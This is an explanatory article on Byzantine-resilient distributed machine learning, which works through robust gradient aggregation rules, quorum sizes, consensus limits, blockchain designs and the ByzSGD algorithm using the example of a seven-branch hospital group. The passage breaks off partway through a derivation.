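# Byzantine-resilient distributed learning without a trusted server

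## Training one model across many branches

Byzantine-resilient distributed learning is the study of how several computers can train one machine-learning model together when some of them may malfunction or work against the rest. In many arrangements, each computer keeps its own data. Most researchers protect the training against bad contributors but assume that the central computer, which combines the contributions, works correctly. A few do not make this assumption.

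In *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) give the example of an organisation with many branches and sensitive data, such as a hospital or a bank, that wants to train a model among its branches. They argue that both the branch machines and the central server should withstand deliberate attack. The example takes up two sentences of their introduction, and their experiments use public datasets of small images, so the details of the example have to come from elsewhere.

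Suppose a hospital group with seven branches wants a model to flag suspicious scans. Each branch keeps its own patients' scans on one machine. At most two of the seven machines are faulty or under an intruder's control, and nobody knows which.

### One step of training

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, written $\theta$. The largest network that El-Mhamdi and colleagues list has about 63 million parameters. A loss function $L(\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on the data, and its gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ lists the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases. A small step against the gradient therefore lowers the loss. Computing the exact gradient requires all the data, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates it from a small random sample, the mini-batch, and takes many steps that are quick to compute but slightly wrong.

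With several machines the work divides naturally. The branch machines are the workers: they hold training data and compute gradients. A parameter server, or server for short, holds the model. At step $t$ the server sends the current parameters $\theta_t$ to all $n$ workers. Worker $i$ draws a mini-batch from its own data, computes a gradient estimate $g_t^{(i)}$ and sends it back. The server averages what it receives and updates the model:

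$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_t^{(i)}$$

The learning rate $\eta_t$ is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. Each branch receives parameters and sends out gradients, while its scans stay in the branch.

### What a Byzantine machine may do

Lamport, Shostak and Pease introduced the Byzantine failure in 1982 as a worst case for distributed computing. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues, 2022) compares it with milder faults, in which a machine crashes and loses its internal state, omits some replies, or responds too early or too late. A Byzantine machine may do any of these things or anything else. The definition depends only on behaviour, so a branch that mislabels its scans because of a software bug is Byzantine, as is one that an intruder has taken over. Machines that follow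 the protocol are called honest.

In their mathematical analysis, El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that a single adversary controls and coordinates all the Byzantine machines. This adversary sees every worker's full training data and every gradient and model sent over the network, but it can send or withhold messages only from the machines it controls. Recipients can verify who sent a message, so no Byzantine machine can pose as another or invent extra machines. Without this check, two captured branches could pose as two hundred and outvote the rest.

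The theory assumes an adversary who sees everything, which is more than any real intruder knows. This is deliberate, because a defence that works against such an adversary also works against one who sees less. But since the assumed adversary can already read every patient's record, the theory addresses only whether the model is trained correctly, not whether the records stay private.

A single Byzantine worker can make plain averaging fail. Suppose the model has one parameter, so that each gradient is one number, and six honest branches send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. Their average is 1.0. If a seventh, Byzantine branch sends −41, the average becomes −5, and the server takes a step in the wrong direction, five times as long as it should be. To make an average of $n$ gradients equal any target $U$, a worker that knows the other gradients sends $nU$ minus their sum, here 7 × (−5) − 6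 = −41. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that the same attack works on every weighted sum with fixed non-zero weights, so giving bigger branches more weight does not help.

### Replacing the average

The remedy is to replace the average with a different aggregation rule, a function that combines many gradients into one. Three such rules matter below. For each, the operator must choose $f$, the maximum number of Byzantine workers to withstand, even if only to check whether the rule's guarantee applies.

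The coordinate-wise median is the simplest. It takes the median of each parameter's entries separately:

$$\mathrm{Median}(x_1,\dots,x_n)[k] = \mathrm{median}(x_1[k],\dots,x_n[k])$$

If five honest branches send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and two Byzantine ones both send −41, the median is 0.9. As long as fewer than half the workers are Byzantine ($f < n/2$, so at most three out of seven), each entry of the median lies between entries sent by honest workers. However, the median loses most of the benefit of averaging, which partly cancels random errors in the workers' estimates. That cancelling is a large part of the reason for using many workers.

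Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, looks at whole vectors. An obvious first idea is to pick the worker's vector that has the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Two colluding workers can defeat it. Keep the same five honest values and let one Byzantine branch send 595 and the other 100. The number 100 is exactly the average of all seven, and the average is the point that minimises the sum of squared distances, so the server picks 100. Krum escapes the trap by ignoring remote vectors. Each vector gets a score from its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours only, and the vector with the lowest score wins:

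$$s(i) = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{nearest } n-f-2} \lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2$$

For seven workers and $f = 2$, that means three neighbours. The middle honest values now score 0.06, and the forged value of 100 scores over 29,000. The proof requires $2f + 2 < n$, which is just satisfied here, since $6 < 7$.

Minimum-diameter averaging (MDA) is the rule that El-Mhamdi and colleagues chose. It searches all subsets of $n-f$ vectors for the one whose two most distant members are closest together, and averages that subset:

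$$S = \arg\min_{|X| = n-f}\ \max_{x,y \in X}\lVert x-y\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{MDA}(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{x\in S} x$$

MDA needs $n \ge 2f+1$, so it needs at least five workers to tolerate two Byzantine ones. With five, the three honest workers might send gradients of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 while the two Byzantine workers both send −4. Of the ten possible subsets of three gradients, the all-honest one has a diameter of 0.3, while the other nine each contain at least one −4 and have diameters of 5 or more. MDA therefore averages the three honest gradients and returns 1.13.

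The Byzantine pair could do better by each sending 0.85. The subset {0.85, 0.85, 1.0} has a diameter of only 0.15, so it beats the honest subset, and MDA returns its average, 0.9. If the pair moves down to 0.7 or below, their subset is no longer narrower than the honest one, so this attack cannot pull the result below about 0.8. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove the general bound. The $n-f$ honest vectors are themselves a candidate subset, so the winning subset is never wider than they are. It also has more than $f$ members, so at least one of them is honest. Every vector in the winning subset, and therefore their average, lies within the honest diameter of an honest gradient.

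Blanchard and colleagues considered the smallest-diameter idea in 2017 but set it aside because the number of subsets grows too quickly. Seven workers with two faults give 21 subsets, but twenty workers with eight faults give 125,970. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that the extra computation is acceptable because their systems spend most of their time waiting for the network. It is hardly a problem for a hospital group with a handful of branches, which would have few subsets to check.

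*Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) compares such rules by how far their output can stray from the honest average, as a multiple of the largest distance between any two honest workers' vectors. With seven workers, two of them Byzantine, its formulas give upper bounds of 0.8 for MDA, about 2.3 for a variant of Krum, and about 3.1 for the coordinate-wise median on any model of realistic size. No rule can guarantee less than 0.4 in this setting.

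### How much honest gradients may disagree

All of these bounds are relative to the spread of the honest gradients. If the honest workers scatter widely, a false gradient can sit among them unremarked and still point the wrong way. So the convergence proofs for the early rules add a condition on noise. For MDA it reads, for some $\kappa > 1$:

$$\kappa\,\frac{2f}{n-f}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g - \mathbb{E}g\rVert^2}\ \le\ \lVert \nabla L(\theta)\rVert$$

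The square root is the typical error of one honest worker's estimate, and the right-hand side is the length of the true gradient. With seven workers, two of them Byzantine, the fraction is 0.8, so the typical error must stay below 1.25 times the gradient's length. Krum's condition has the same form, but its factor here is about 7.3, so the error must stay below about 14 per cent of the gradient's length.

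Larger mini-batches help, but slowly, since quadrupling the batch size halves the error. El-Mhamdi and colleagues checked the condition on their image task over the first 100 steps. A batch of 128 satisfied MDA's requirement when they declared one Byzantine worker, but when they declared five, even 256, the largest batch they tried, was too small. Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several low-scoring vectors, did not meet its own requirement at any batch size they tested.

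As training succeeds, the true gradient shrinks towards zero but the sampling noise generally does not, so the condition eventually fails. Blanchard and colleagues prove that training brings the model to a region where the loss is "almost flat", and they acknowledge that Byzantine workers can exploit the noise there to bias the server's choice. Farhadkhani and colleagues count this condition among assumptions that are often violated in practice, and argue that these assumptions made the field's foundations fragile.

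Their own repair is momentum. Each honest worker sends a running average of its recent gradients in place of the latest one:

$$m_t^{(i)} = \beta\, m_{t-1}^{(i)} + (1-\beta)\, g_t^{(i)}$$

With $\beta = 0.9$ and noise that is independent from step to step, the random part of what a worker sends eventually shrinks to about 23 per cent of its former size. The honest messages are then more alike, which makes it harder for a malicious message to go unnoticed. But the running average includes gradients from earlier versions of the model and so lags behind the true gradient, so Farhadkhani and colleagues needed a new style of proof. It assumes only unbiased gradients with bounded noise and a smooth loss, and it covers any $f < n/2$. In their experiments on three image datasets with four attacks, combining momentum with a robust rule worked best, and either one alone did poorly against some attacks.

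Another repair, known as pre-aggregation, is to mix the vectors before applying the aggregation rule. In nearest-neighbour mixing, the server replaces each vector with the average of its $n-f$ nearest vectors (itself included) and then applies, say, Krum. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, show that this combination reaches the best possible error up to a constant factor, which matters for small groups. With 100 workers, one of them Byzantine, mixing lowers the bound they cite on Krum's worst-case coefficient from about 6 to under 0.6. With seven workers, two of them Byzantine, the bound rises from 10 to 35, so it shows no benefit from mixing for the hospital group.

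Bucketing, which averages the vectors in small random groups before aggregating them, has a similar problem. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) applies it to workers' momentum for Muon, an optimiser that orthogonalises the momentum before each update. With 13 buckets of at most two workers, eight Byzantine workers can spoil eight buckets, so most buckets can be corrupted even though most workers are honest. Seven branches would make four buckets, and two Byzantine branches could spoil half of them.

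### Worker-only robustness in 2025 and 2026

*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) describes a shift from analysing these rules one by one to using general conditions that many of them satisfy. The resulting error bounds depend on the share of Byzantine workers and on how much the honest workers' data differ. The setting has hardly changed. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) still assumes one central server and fewer than half the workers misbehaving. It shows that arbitrary messages damage a model's performance on new data more than poisoned training data do.

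Some recent work requires more trust in the server. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) gives the server a clean dataset. The server tests each worker's model on that data, splits the models into two groups by loss, and averages only the low-loss group. The method needs just one honest worker besides the server, far fewer than any voting rule requires, but it depends entirely on the server and its data being trustworthy.

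Differences between workers' data remain a problem. *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning* assumes that all workers draw from the same distribution, but seven hospital branches with different patients will not. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* reports that older attacks become much more effective and badly degrade existing defences when recalibrated to the wider spread that differing data naturally produces. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* reports that naively compressing messages to save bandwidth can also severely weaken a robust rule.

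Byzantine resilience has a drawback even when nobody attacks. MDA set for two Byzantine branches discards two branches' gradients at every step, even if all seven branches are honest. It drops the gradients that fit least well with the rest, so if one branch is a children's hospital, its gradients may be dropped nearly every time. Yang, Shi and Li (2025) analysed the no-attack case theoretically in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*. Chen and colleagues extended the analysis and measured the effect by training an image classifier with 16 workers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They used the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest few values for each parameter and averages the rest. The Byzantine workers sent random noise, which is a crude attack.

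| Byzantine workers the rule allows for | None present, similar data | None present, very different data | Four present, similar data | Four present, very different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.24% | 65.61% | 10.01% | 10.01% |
| 3 | 78.28% | 51.87% | 25.70% | 11.46% |
| 4 | 77.93% | 48.47% | 75.80% | 54.58% |
| 7 | 77.87% | 43.38% | 74.02% | 43.69% |

Full protection lowers the model's accuracy by less than two and a half percentage points when the workers' data are alike. The loss grows to 22 points, a third of the model's accuracy, when the data differ a lot, even with no attacker. But if the operator allows for three Byzantine workers and there are four, accuracy falls close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. An operator who does not know the true number therefore has good reason to guess high, although doing so reduces accuracy most when the branches' data differ.

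This loss may depend a good deal on the rule. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) reports only a marginal loss without attacks, using a rule fast enough for large networks. That is encouraging, but a hospital group would want to see the loss measured on branches that differ as much as its own.

Every rule so far runs on the server, so none of them helps if the server itself is Byzantine, because it can write anything into the model. The hospital group in the example therefore has five server copies, which are separate machines that each hold their own version of the model, and at most one of them is Byzantine. ByzSGD, the algorithm of El-Mhamdi and colleagues, needs at least seven workers and five server copies to tolerate two Byzantine workers and one Byzantine server when there is no known limit on how long a message takes.

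## What an untrusted server changes

An intruder who controls the server can skip the aggregation rule. *EIFL* (2026), which proposes a way to protect a model from its own server, notes that existing Byzantine-robust schemes assume the server is reliable.

### What a hostile server can do

A hostile server can send out a false model. El-Mhamdi and colleagues programmed one server to do so in four ways. It multiplied the correct model by a negative number, replaced the weights with random numbers, set a random 10 per cent of them to zero (which imitates an unreliable connection), or multiplied every weight by about 1.035. The last change is hard to notice in any one step, but if the only server repeated it at every step, the weights would double in about 20 steps, apart from any changes made by training. The honest branches could not repair this because they send back only gradients, which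 the server can ignore.

An untrusted server can also equivocate by sending different models to different workers in the same step. Suppose the loss is $\theta^2/2$, so the gradient is $\theta$. If the server sends $\theta = 1$ to three honest workers and $\theta = -1$ to three others, they correctly return gradients of 1 and −1. Anyone who saw only the gradients would think half the workers were faulty.

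Finally, the server can send nothing, whether through malice or a simple crash. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) points out that a single crashed server can stop all training.

### Why copies of the server drift apart

The obvious remedy is to use several servers. In the hospital group, each branch sends its gradient to all five server copies, receives their models, and takes the coordinate-wise median of those models. If the four honest copies held identical models, the median would be that model, whatever the Byzantine copy sent.

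Honest server copies do not stay identical. Suppose the five honest gradients are again 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the two Byzantine branches both send 0.7 to server copy A and 1.3 to server copy B. Both copies run MDA correctly. At A, the five gradients closest together are 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, with an average of 0.82. At B, they are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.3, with an average of 1.18. Both averages lie within the range of the honest gradients, which is all MDA guarantees, but the two copies make different updates.

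With a learning rate of 0.1, the models move 0.036 further apart in that step. If the same gradients recurred for 100 steps, the gap would be 3.6, while a copy that averaged only the honest gradients would have moved by 10. Real gradients change as the model moves, so the gap may not grow this steadily. But a neural network has many parameter settings with low loss, and MDA does not make two copies converge to the same one. Once the copies have separated, the median is also less useful, because it treats each parameter separately and can combine parameters from different copies into a model that no server has trained.

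Checking the sender's identity does not prevent this attack, because both messages come from the Byzantine branch. Copies A and B can detect the contradiction only by comparing what they received.

### How many machines it takes

The number of machines a group needs depends on the assumptions made about the network. In a synchronous network, message delays have a known limit. A machine waits that long and treats any message still missing as a fault. All honest messages have arrived by then, so the honest majority that MDA needs, $n \ge 2f+1$, is enough.

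An asynchronous network has no such time limit, so a crashed machine looks exactly like a slow one. Bracha and Toueg (1985) explain in *Asynchronous Consensus and Broadcast Protocols* that a machine therefore cannot wait for more than $n-f$ messages, because all $f$ faulty machines might never send any. If a server copy in a seven-branch group waited for six gradients, two silent branches could halt the training permanently.

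But the missing messages may not be the faulty ones. The two branches that a server copy does not wait for could be honest and slow, while both Byzantine branches answered at once. So up to $f$ of the messages in the quorum $q$ may be Byzantine, and the honest ones still have to outnumber them, which requires $q \ge 2f+1$. Together, the two conditions for the workers are:

$$2f_w + 1 \ \le\ q_w \ \le\ n_w - f_w \quad\Rightarrow\quad n_w \ge 3f_w + 1$$

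With two Byzantine branches out of seven, $q_w$ must be exactly five, so each server copy waits for five of the seven gradients. With six branches, it could wait for only four gradients, and two of those might be Byzantine, which leaves no honest majority.

For the models that the server copies send, El-Mhamdi and colleagues require one more message:

$$2f_{ps} + 2 \ \le\ q_{ps} \ \le\ n_{ps} - f_{ps} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n_{ps} \ge 3f_{ps} + 2$$

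With one Byzantine server copy out of five, a machine waits for four of the five models. A quorum of $2f_{ps}+1$, here three, would already keep the median within the honest range, and the fourth model is used to pull drifting copies back together. One appendix to the ByzSGD paper gives the minimum number of server copies as $3f_{ps}+1$, but that cannot be right for ByzSGD, because with four copies and one fault the quorum would have to be at least four and at most three.

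| Byzantine machines of one kind | Workers needed, synchronous | Workers needed, asynchronous | Gradients to wait for | Server copies needed, asynchronous | Models to wait for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 11 | 8 |

The version of ByzSGD for synchronous networks needs only $2f_w+1$ workers but still needs $3f_{ps}+2$ server copies. In most steps, each worker fetches only one model to reduce the number of messages, and one of the checks on that model requires more than $3f_{ps}$ server copies.

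Quorums also cause drift without any attack. If all seven branches are honest but their messages arrive in a different order at each server copy, one copy may update from branches 1 to 5 and another from branches 3 to 7.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe tolerating one third Byzantine machines as optimal in an asynchronous network. Bracha and Toueg had proved this limit for exact agreement, where all honest machines must settle on the same value. To see why, suppose there are six machines, two of them Byzantine, and the four honest machines form two pairs with very slow messages between them. Each machine can wait for only four messages, so each pair proceeds with its own two and the two from the Byzantine machines. If the Byzantine machines send messages supporting 0 to one pair and 1 to the other, the pairs can settle on different values.

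With seven machines, each one waits for five messages. Any two groups of five share at least three machines, at least one of which is honest and sends the same message to both groups. Protocols for exact agreement rely on this overlap. ByzSGD does not aim for exact agreement, so Bracha and Toueg's proof does not by itself show that one third is the best possible bound for training. The quorum inequalities do show that no rule needing an honest majority in every quorum can do better.

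### Making every copy apply the same updates

State machine replication has for decades been a standard way to keep copies of a server identical in distributed computing. All copies start in the same state and apply the same updates in the same order. If each update has only one possible result, the honest copies stay in the same state and, to an outsider, behave like one reliable server. The difficult part is getting all the honest copies to agree on which update comes next, a problem known as consensus.

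Consensus would stop the attack on copies A and B. Before running MDA, the server copies would agree on one gradient, either 0.7 or 1.3, from each Byzantine branch, and on which branches to include in the step. Every honest copy would then calculate the same average. With one Byzantine server copy, exact agreement needs four copies in total, while ByzSGD needs five. The server copies would still need MDA or another robust rule, because they could agree on a harmful gradient.

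Blanchard and colleagues considered two ways of applying state machine replication to learning and found neither satisfactory in a realistic setting. The machines could agree on a sample of data and each compute the update from it, or they could agree on the update itself. Agreeing on data would not suit the hospital group, whose scans stay in their branches. The objections to agreeing on updates are that consensus in an asynchronous network may never finish and that it takes too many resources for large models.

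### When consensus may never finish

Suppose the five server copies must decide whether to include a late gradient, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision in an asynchronous network if even one machine might crash. This holds even when no machine is Byzantine, every message eventually arrives intact, and only one machine has to decide.

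The proof is about undecided states, from which the system could still end at either 0 or 1, depending on the order of later events. It first shows that at least one starting state is undecided. If none were, the machines' initial votes would always determine the outcome. A set of votes that leads to 0 can be turned into one that leads to 1 by changing one machine's vote at a time, so at some step, changing one machine's vote would flip the outcome. But if that machine crashes before it sends anything, the other four have the same information in both cases and must reach the same decision, which is a contradiction.

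Fischer and colleagues next prove that the system can stay undecided. From any undecided state, and for any message waiting for delivery, some sequence of events ends with the delivery of that message and leaves the system undecided. If there were no such sequence, the outcome would at some point depend on what one machine did next. That machine could stop responding then, and the others would have to decide without information about what it had done.

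Repeating this step produces an endless run in which every machine keeps working and every message arrives, but no machine reaches a decision. The protocol gets stuck because it has to allow for a crash and cannot tell a crash from a delay.

The theorem still leaves room for real systems to reach consensus, because the endless run needs an unlucky order of messages at every stage. Fischer and colleagues suggest requiring only that the protocol finish with probability 1, and Bracha and Toueg achieved this by assuming some randomness in which messages arrive first. Their protocol for malicious faults tolerates up to $\lfloor (n-1)/3 \rfloor$ faulty processes out of $n$, or two out of seven.

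Assuming partial synchrony is another way to avoid the problem. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, studied networks between the synchronous and asynchronous extremes. In one version, message delay has a fixed but unknown limit. In another, the limit is known but holds only after some unknown time, which they call the global stabilization time. Until then, messages may arrive late or not at all.

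Protocols for this setting guarantee safety, meaning that no two honest machines ever decide differently, however badly the network behaves. They guarantee termination, meaning that every honest machine eventually decides, only once the network has become reliable for long enough. If the links between the hospital's server copies failed overnight, training might pause, but the honest copies would not commit to different updates. When the links recovered, the copies would continue from the same state.

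Dwork and colleagues show that Byzantine consensus under partial synchrony is possible with $f$ faulty machines exactly when there are at least $3f+1$ machines in total. Unforgeable signatures do not improve this bound, although in a fully synchronous network they allow consensus with any number of faults. The bound concerns only agreement, so if most of the branches were Byzantine, the server copies could agree on every gradient and still compute a worthless median.

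### What consensus would cost

El-Mhamdi and colleagues object to state machine replication mainly because of the communication it requires. To stay in the same state, server copies would have to agree on the order of all updates, and they expect this to require frequent exchanges and retransmissions of gradients and models that can be hundreds of megabytes. Since distributed training already spends most of its time waiting for the network, they call replication impractical here. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* adds that replication takes several rounds of communication for each training step.

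This objection is convincing only if the gradients themselves pass through the consensus protocol. The server copies can instead use the protocol to agree on hashes of the gradients, while the gradients are sent separately. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and finding two files with the same string is infeasible in practice. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes, so the hashes of the seven gradients total 224 bytes.

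The largest network that El-Mhamdi and colleagues list takes up 239 MB. If seven branches each send a gradient of that size to five server copies, they transmit about 8.4 GB per step. ByzSGD also requires these transmissions. If each server copy then sent hashes of the seven gradients to the other four copies in each of four rounds, that would add about 18 kB, plus signatures.

Consensus could reduce traffic from the servers to the branches. In asynchronous ByzSGD, every server copy sends its whole model to every branch, which adds another 8.4 GB. If the honest copies held identical models, a branch could download one model and compare its hash with those from the other server copies. Two matching hashes would be enough, because at most one copy is Byzantine. With one download for each of the seven branches, the models would total 1.7 GB.

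With hashes, the extra rounds add proportionally more time for small models than for large ones, although the objection concerns large ones. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a branch needs about ten seconds to send its 239 MB gradient to five server copies. If each of four consensus rounds takes 20 milliseconds, they add 80 milliseconds, or less than one per cent. For the smallest network in the same list, at 0.3 MB, sending the gradients takes only about 12 milliseconds, so the extra rounds would take up most of the total time.

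A server copy cannot compute anything from the hash of a gradient it never received. A Byzantine branch could exploit this by sending its gradient to one server copy and only the hash to the others. To guard against this, the copies can include a gradient only when at least two of them confirm that they hold it. At least one of those two is honest and can pass it on. Each server copy still receives each gradient about once, from the branch or from another copy.

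The honest copies' results must also match to the last bit. Computers round each addition, so adding the same gradients in a different order can change the last digits, and any change produces a completely different hash. All the server copies would need to do the arithmetic in exactly the same way, which can be difficult on different hardware. ByzSGD doesn't require exact matches, and its server copies can keep working through network delays that would make a consensus protocol wait.

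So the argument about overhead does not rule out consensus for a group with five server copies and good connections. The experiments in the main part of El-Mhamdi and colleagues' paper do not settle whether consensus would be practical there, because their baseline is ordinary training in TensorFlow, a standard machine-learning framework, not a replicated server.

### Blockchains and committees

Several designs apply consensus to learning, usually with a blockchain. A blockchain is a form of state machine replication in which many machines keep a shared record. Each block of new entries contains the hash of the previous block, so nobody can alter an old entry without changing every later block. The hospital group needs to know who computes the new model and whether anyone else checks the calculation before the model enters the record.

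*When Machine Learning Meets Blockchain* (2018) introduced LearningChain, which runs on the Ethereum blockchain without a fixed central server. It adds random noise to protect each party's data and filters gradients with its own rule. But one machine still acts as the parameter server in each round. According to *PIRATE* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2019), the machines compete for that role by solving a computational puzzle. The next round's server checks the previous update and can return to an earlier model if it finds a fault.

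Zhou and colleagues point out that two Byzantine leaders in a row can defeat this check. The first writes a false model into the record, and the second correctly updates that model. The honest leader who follows examines only the latest update, finds nothing wrong and approves it. If each of the hospital's seven branches were equally likely to win a round, Byzantine branches would win a given pair of consecutive rounds with probability $(2/7)^2$, or about one in twelve. Over hundreds of rounds, such a pair of wins would almost certainly occur.

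They also criticise LearningChain's filter, which keeps the gradients closest in direction to the sum of all gradients, because a Byzantine worker can control a sum as easily as an average. Storage is another problem, since every machine keeps all past gradients and models. With seven gradients and one model per step, each 239 MB, that would be about 1.9 TB per machine after 1,000 steps. The critics designed a competing system, but the attacks follow from LearningChain's design as they describe it.

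The PIRATE system divides the machines at random into committees. Within a committee, a leader proposes a selection of gradients and an aggregate, and the other members repeat the calculation before they sign the proposal. The committee uses HotStuff, a consensus protocol for partially synchronous networks that changes its leader frequently. Once enough members have signed, the result goes to a neighbouring committee, which adds its own gradients and passes the new result on around a ring until every machine has the combined result. If a leader withholds the result, the neighbouring committee can request it from another member.

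A single leader therefore cannot write a false aggregate into PIRATE's model. However, a central component still decides which machines may take part. It scores their computing power, connection and past behaviour, and removes those with low scores. An intruder who controlled this component could fill the committees with Byzantine machines. The filter also depends on a pretrained detection model, so an error in that model would affect every committee.

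The experiments with PIRATE measured speed and storage, not resistance to attack. Zhou and colleagues simulated a committee of 50 to 100 machines on one small computer, sent 28 MB blocks of data in place of real gradients, and included no malicious machines. PIRATE was faster than LearningChain, and its storage on each machine stayed constant, while LearningChain's grew with every iteration.

Committees do not suit a group as small as seven. A committee of four can reach consensus with one Byzantine member, but a committee of three cannot tolerate any. If the hospital group split this way, its two Byzantine branches would keep at least one committee from reaching consensus, wherever those branches were placed, so all seven would have to form one committee.

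*Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning* (2025) describes two newer designs that also use committees. In FL-PBFT, a committee validates model updates in three phases. An update is final once the committee approves it, whereas a proof-of-work blockchain may later discard a block in favour of another. In BlockDFL, a small, randomly chosen committee votes on each update to the shared model.

*Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) proposes an architecture similar to the hash approach, with large files stored outside the blockchain. Its example committee, like the hospital group, has seven members and tolerates two Byzantine ones, but the paper recommends 20 to 100 members for real use. The architecture stores at least two replicas of each file in different places. If only two replicas existed and Byzantine machines held both, the committee could agree on a file that no honest machine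 could read. According to the paper, the architecture's filters also give only partial protection against attackers who gradually refine their updates to evade them.

A blockchain-based system can still use central servers. In *DP2Guard* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2025), each industrial device splits its gradient into two masked parts and sends them to two different servers. One server looks for malicious gradients and writes its aggregate to the blockchain. The other combines that aggregate with its own part to produce the new model. Han and colleagues assume that both servers follow the protocol and do not collude, although either may try to extract private information. The blockchain prevents anyone from altering the aggregate after it is recorded, but if the server that writes it were Byzantine, the blockchain would preserve a false result. Swarm Learning, a blockchain-based system tested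 on hospital data, likewise has one elected machine merge the models in each round.

Of these designs, PIRATE describes most clearly how other machines can repeat the aggregation before accepting the result. The hospital's server copies could do the same with MDA, provided they all received the same gradients and produced identical results. ByzSGD, by El-Mhamdi and colleagues, avoids both conditions by giving up exact agreement. Its honest server copies may hold slightly different models, which they exchange from time to time to bring them closer together.

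## Server copies that differ and are pulled back together

El-Mhamdi and colleagues call Byzantine-resilient training "easier than consensus" because the server copies may differ slightly. Small shifts in a neural network's parameters usually have little effect on its predictions, and training changes the parameters at every step anyway, whereas two copies of a bank's ledger must match to the cent. The server copies only have to end up close together, at a model that works well. They do not have to agree on an order for the updates, so the impossibility proof of Fischer and colleagues, which is about exact decisions, does not rule this out.

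The idea is related to an older problem called approximate consensus, in which honest machines start with different numbers and must finish with numbers that are very close together and within the range of the honest starting numbers. Training is harder because new gradients change the numbers at every step, so Byzantine branches can push the server copies apart again while they are coming together.

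### One step of training

All honest machines generate the same starting model from a shared random seed. At the start of each step, every server copy sends its model to every branch. Each branch waits for four of the five models and takes their coordinate-wise median.

Suppose the honest copies hold 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 for one parameter, and the Byzantine copy sends −50. A branch that receives 2.00, 2.02, 2.03 and −50 gets a median of 2.01, halfway between the two middle values. A branch that receives all four honest values gets 2.015. So the honest branches also work with slightly different models, but none uses the −50.

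Taking the median of the server copies pulls them back together with little computation. According to *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018), the median's running time grows in proportion to the number of vectors, while Krum's grows with the square of that number. The median also doesn't require an estimate of how many senders are Byzantine.

Each branch computes a gradient at its own median, using a mini-batch of its scans, and sends the gradient to all five server copies. Each copy waits for five of the seven gradients, combines them with MDA and updates its model. It uses only gradients from the current step, so any that arrive later are not used.

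When MDA receives five gradients and allows for two Byzantine ones, it averages three. Each update therefore uses gradients from only three of the seven branches, and an honest branch with a slow connection may rarely contribute. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that another rule with similar guarantees could replace MDA.

Waiting for fewer gradients also increases drift. In the earlier example, two Byzantine branches sent 0.7 to copy A and 1.3 to copy B, and both copies received all seven gradients. If A instead receives only 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and B only 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.3, MDA returns 0.73 at A and 1.27 at B. With a learning rate of 0.1, the two models move 0.053 apart in one step, compared with 0.036 before.

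In most steps the server copies do not communicate with each other. El-Mhamdi and colleagues call a run of $T$ steps the scatter phase. It ends with a gather phase, in which each copy sends its model to the other copies, waits until it has four models including its own, and replaces its model with their coordinate-wise median. The whole algorithm for an asynchronous network is short:

```
Worker, at every step t:
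    wait for models from q_ps server copies
    θ ← coordinate-wise median of these models
    g ← gradient at θ on a new mini-batch of its own data
    send g to every server copy

Server copy, at every step t:
    send θ to every worker
    wait for gradients from q_w workers
    θ ← θ − η_t · MDA(these gradients)
    if t is a multiple of T:
        send θ to every other server copy
        wait until it has q_ps models, including its own
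        θ ← coordinate-wise median of these models
```

The gather phase adds little traffic if it happens rarely. When five server copies each send a 239 MB model to the other four, they transmit about 4.8 GB, compared with about 16.8 GB for an ordinary step. If the copies exchange models once every 333 steps, the exchange adds about 14 MB per step on average.

### How long the copies can train apart

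If the server copies went too long without an exchange, their models would drift far apart. Honest gradients computed at those models would then differ so much that MDA could no longer separate them from false ones. El-Mhamdi and colleagues derive a limit on $T$ to prevent this.

They start by bounding the distance between two MDA results. Let $D_t$ be the largest distance between any two honest gradients at step $t$. Each MDA result lies within $D_t$ of some honest gradient, and any two honest gradients lie within $D_t$ of each other. The results at two honest server copies can therefore differ by at most $3D_t$. In the example with copies A and B, $D_t$ is 0.4, so the limit is 1.2, and the actual difference is 0.53.

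Each copy multiplies its MDA result by the learning rate before updating its model. If A and B start from the same model, then after $\tau$ steps:

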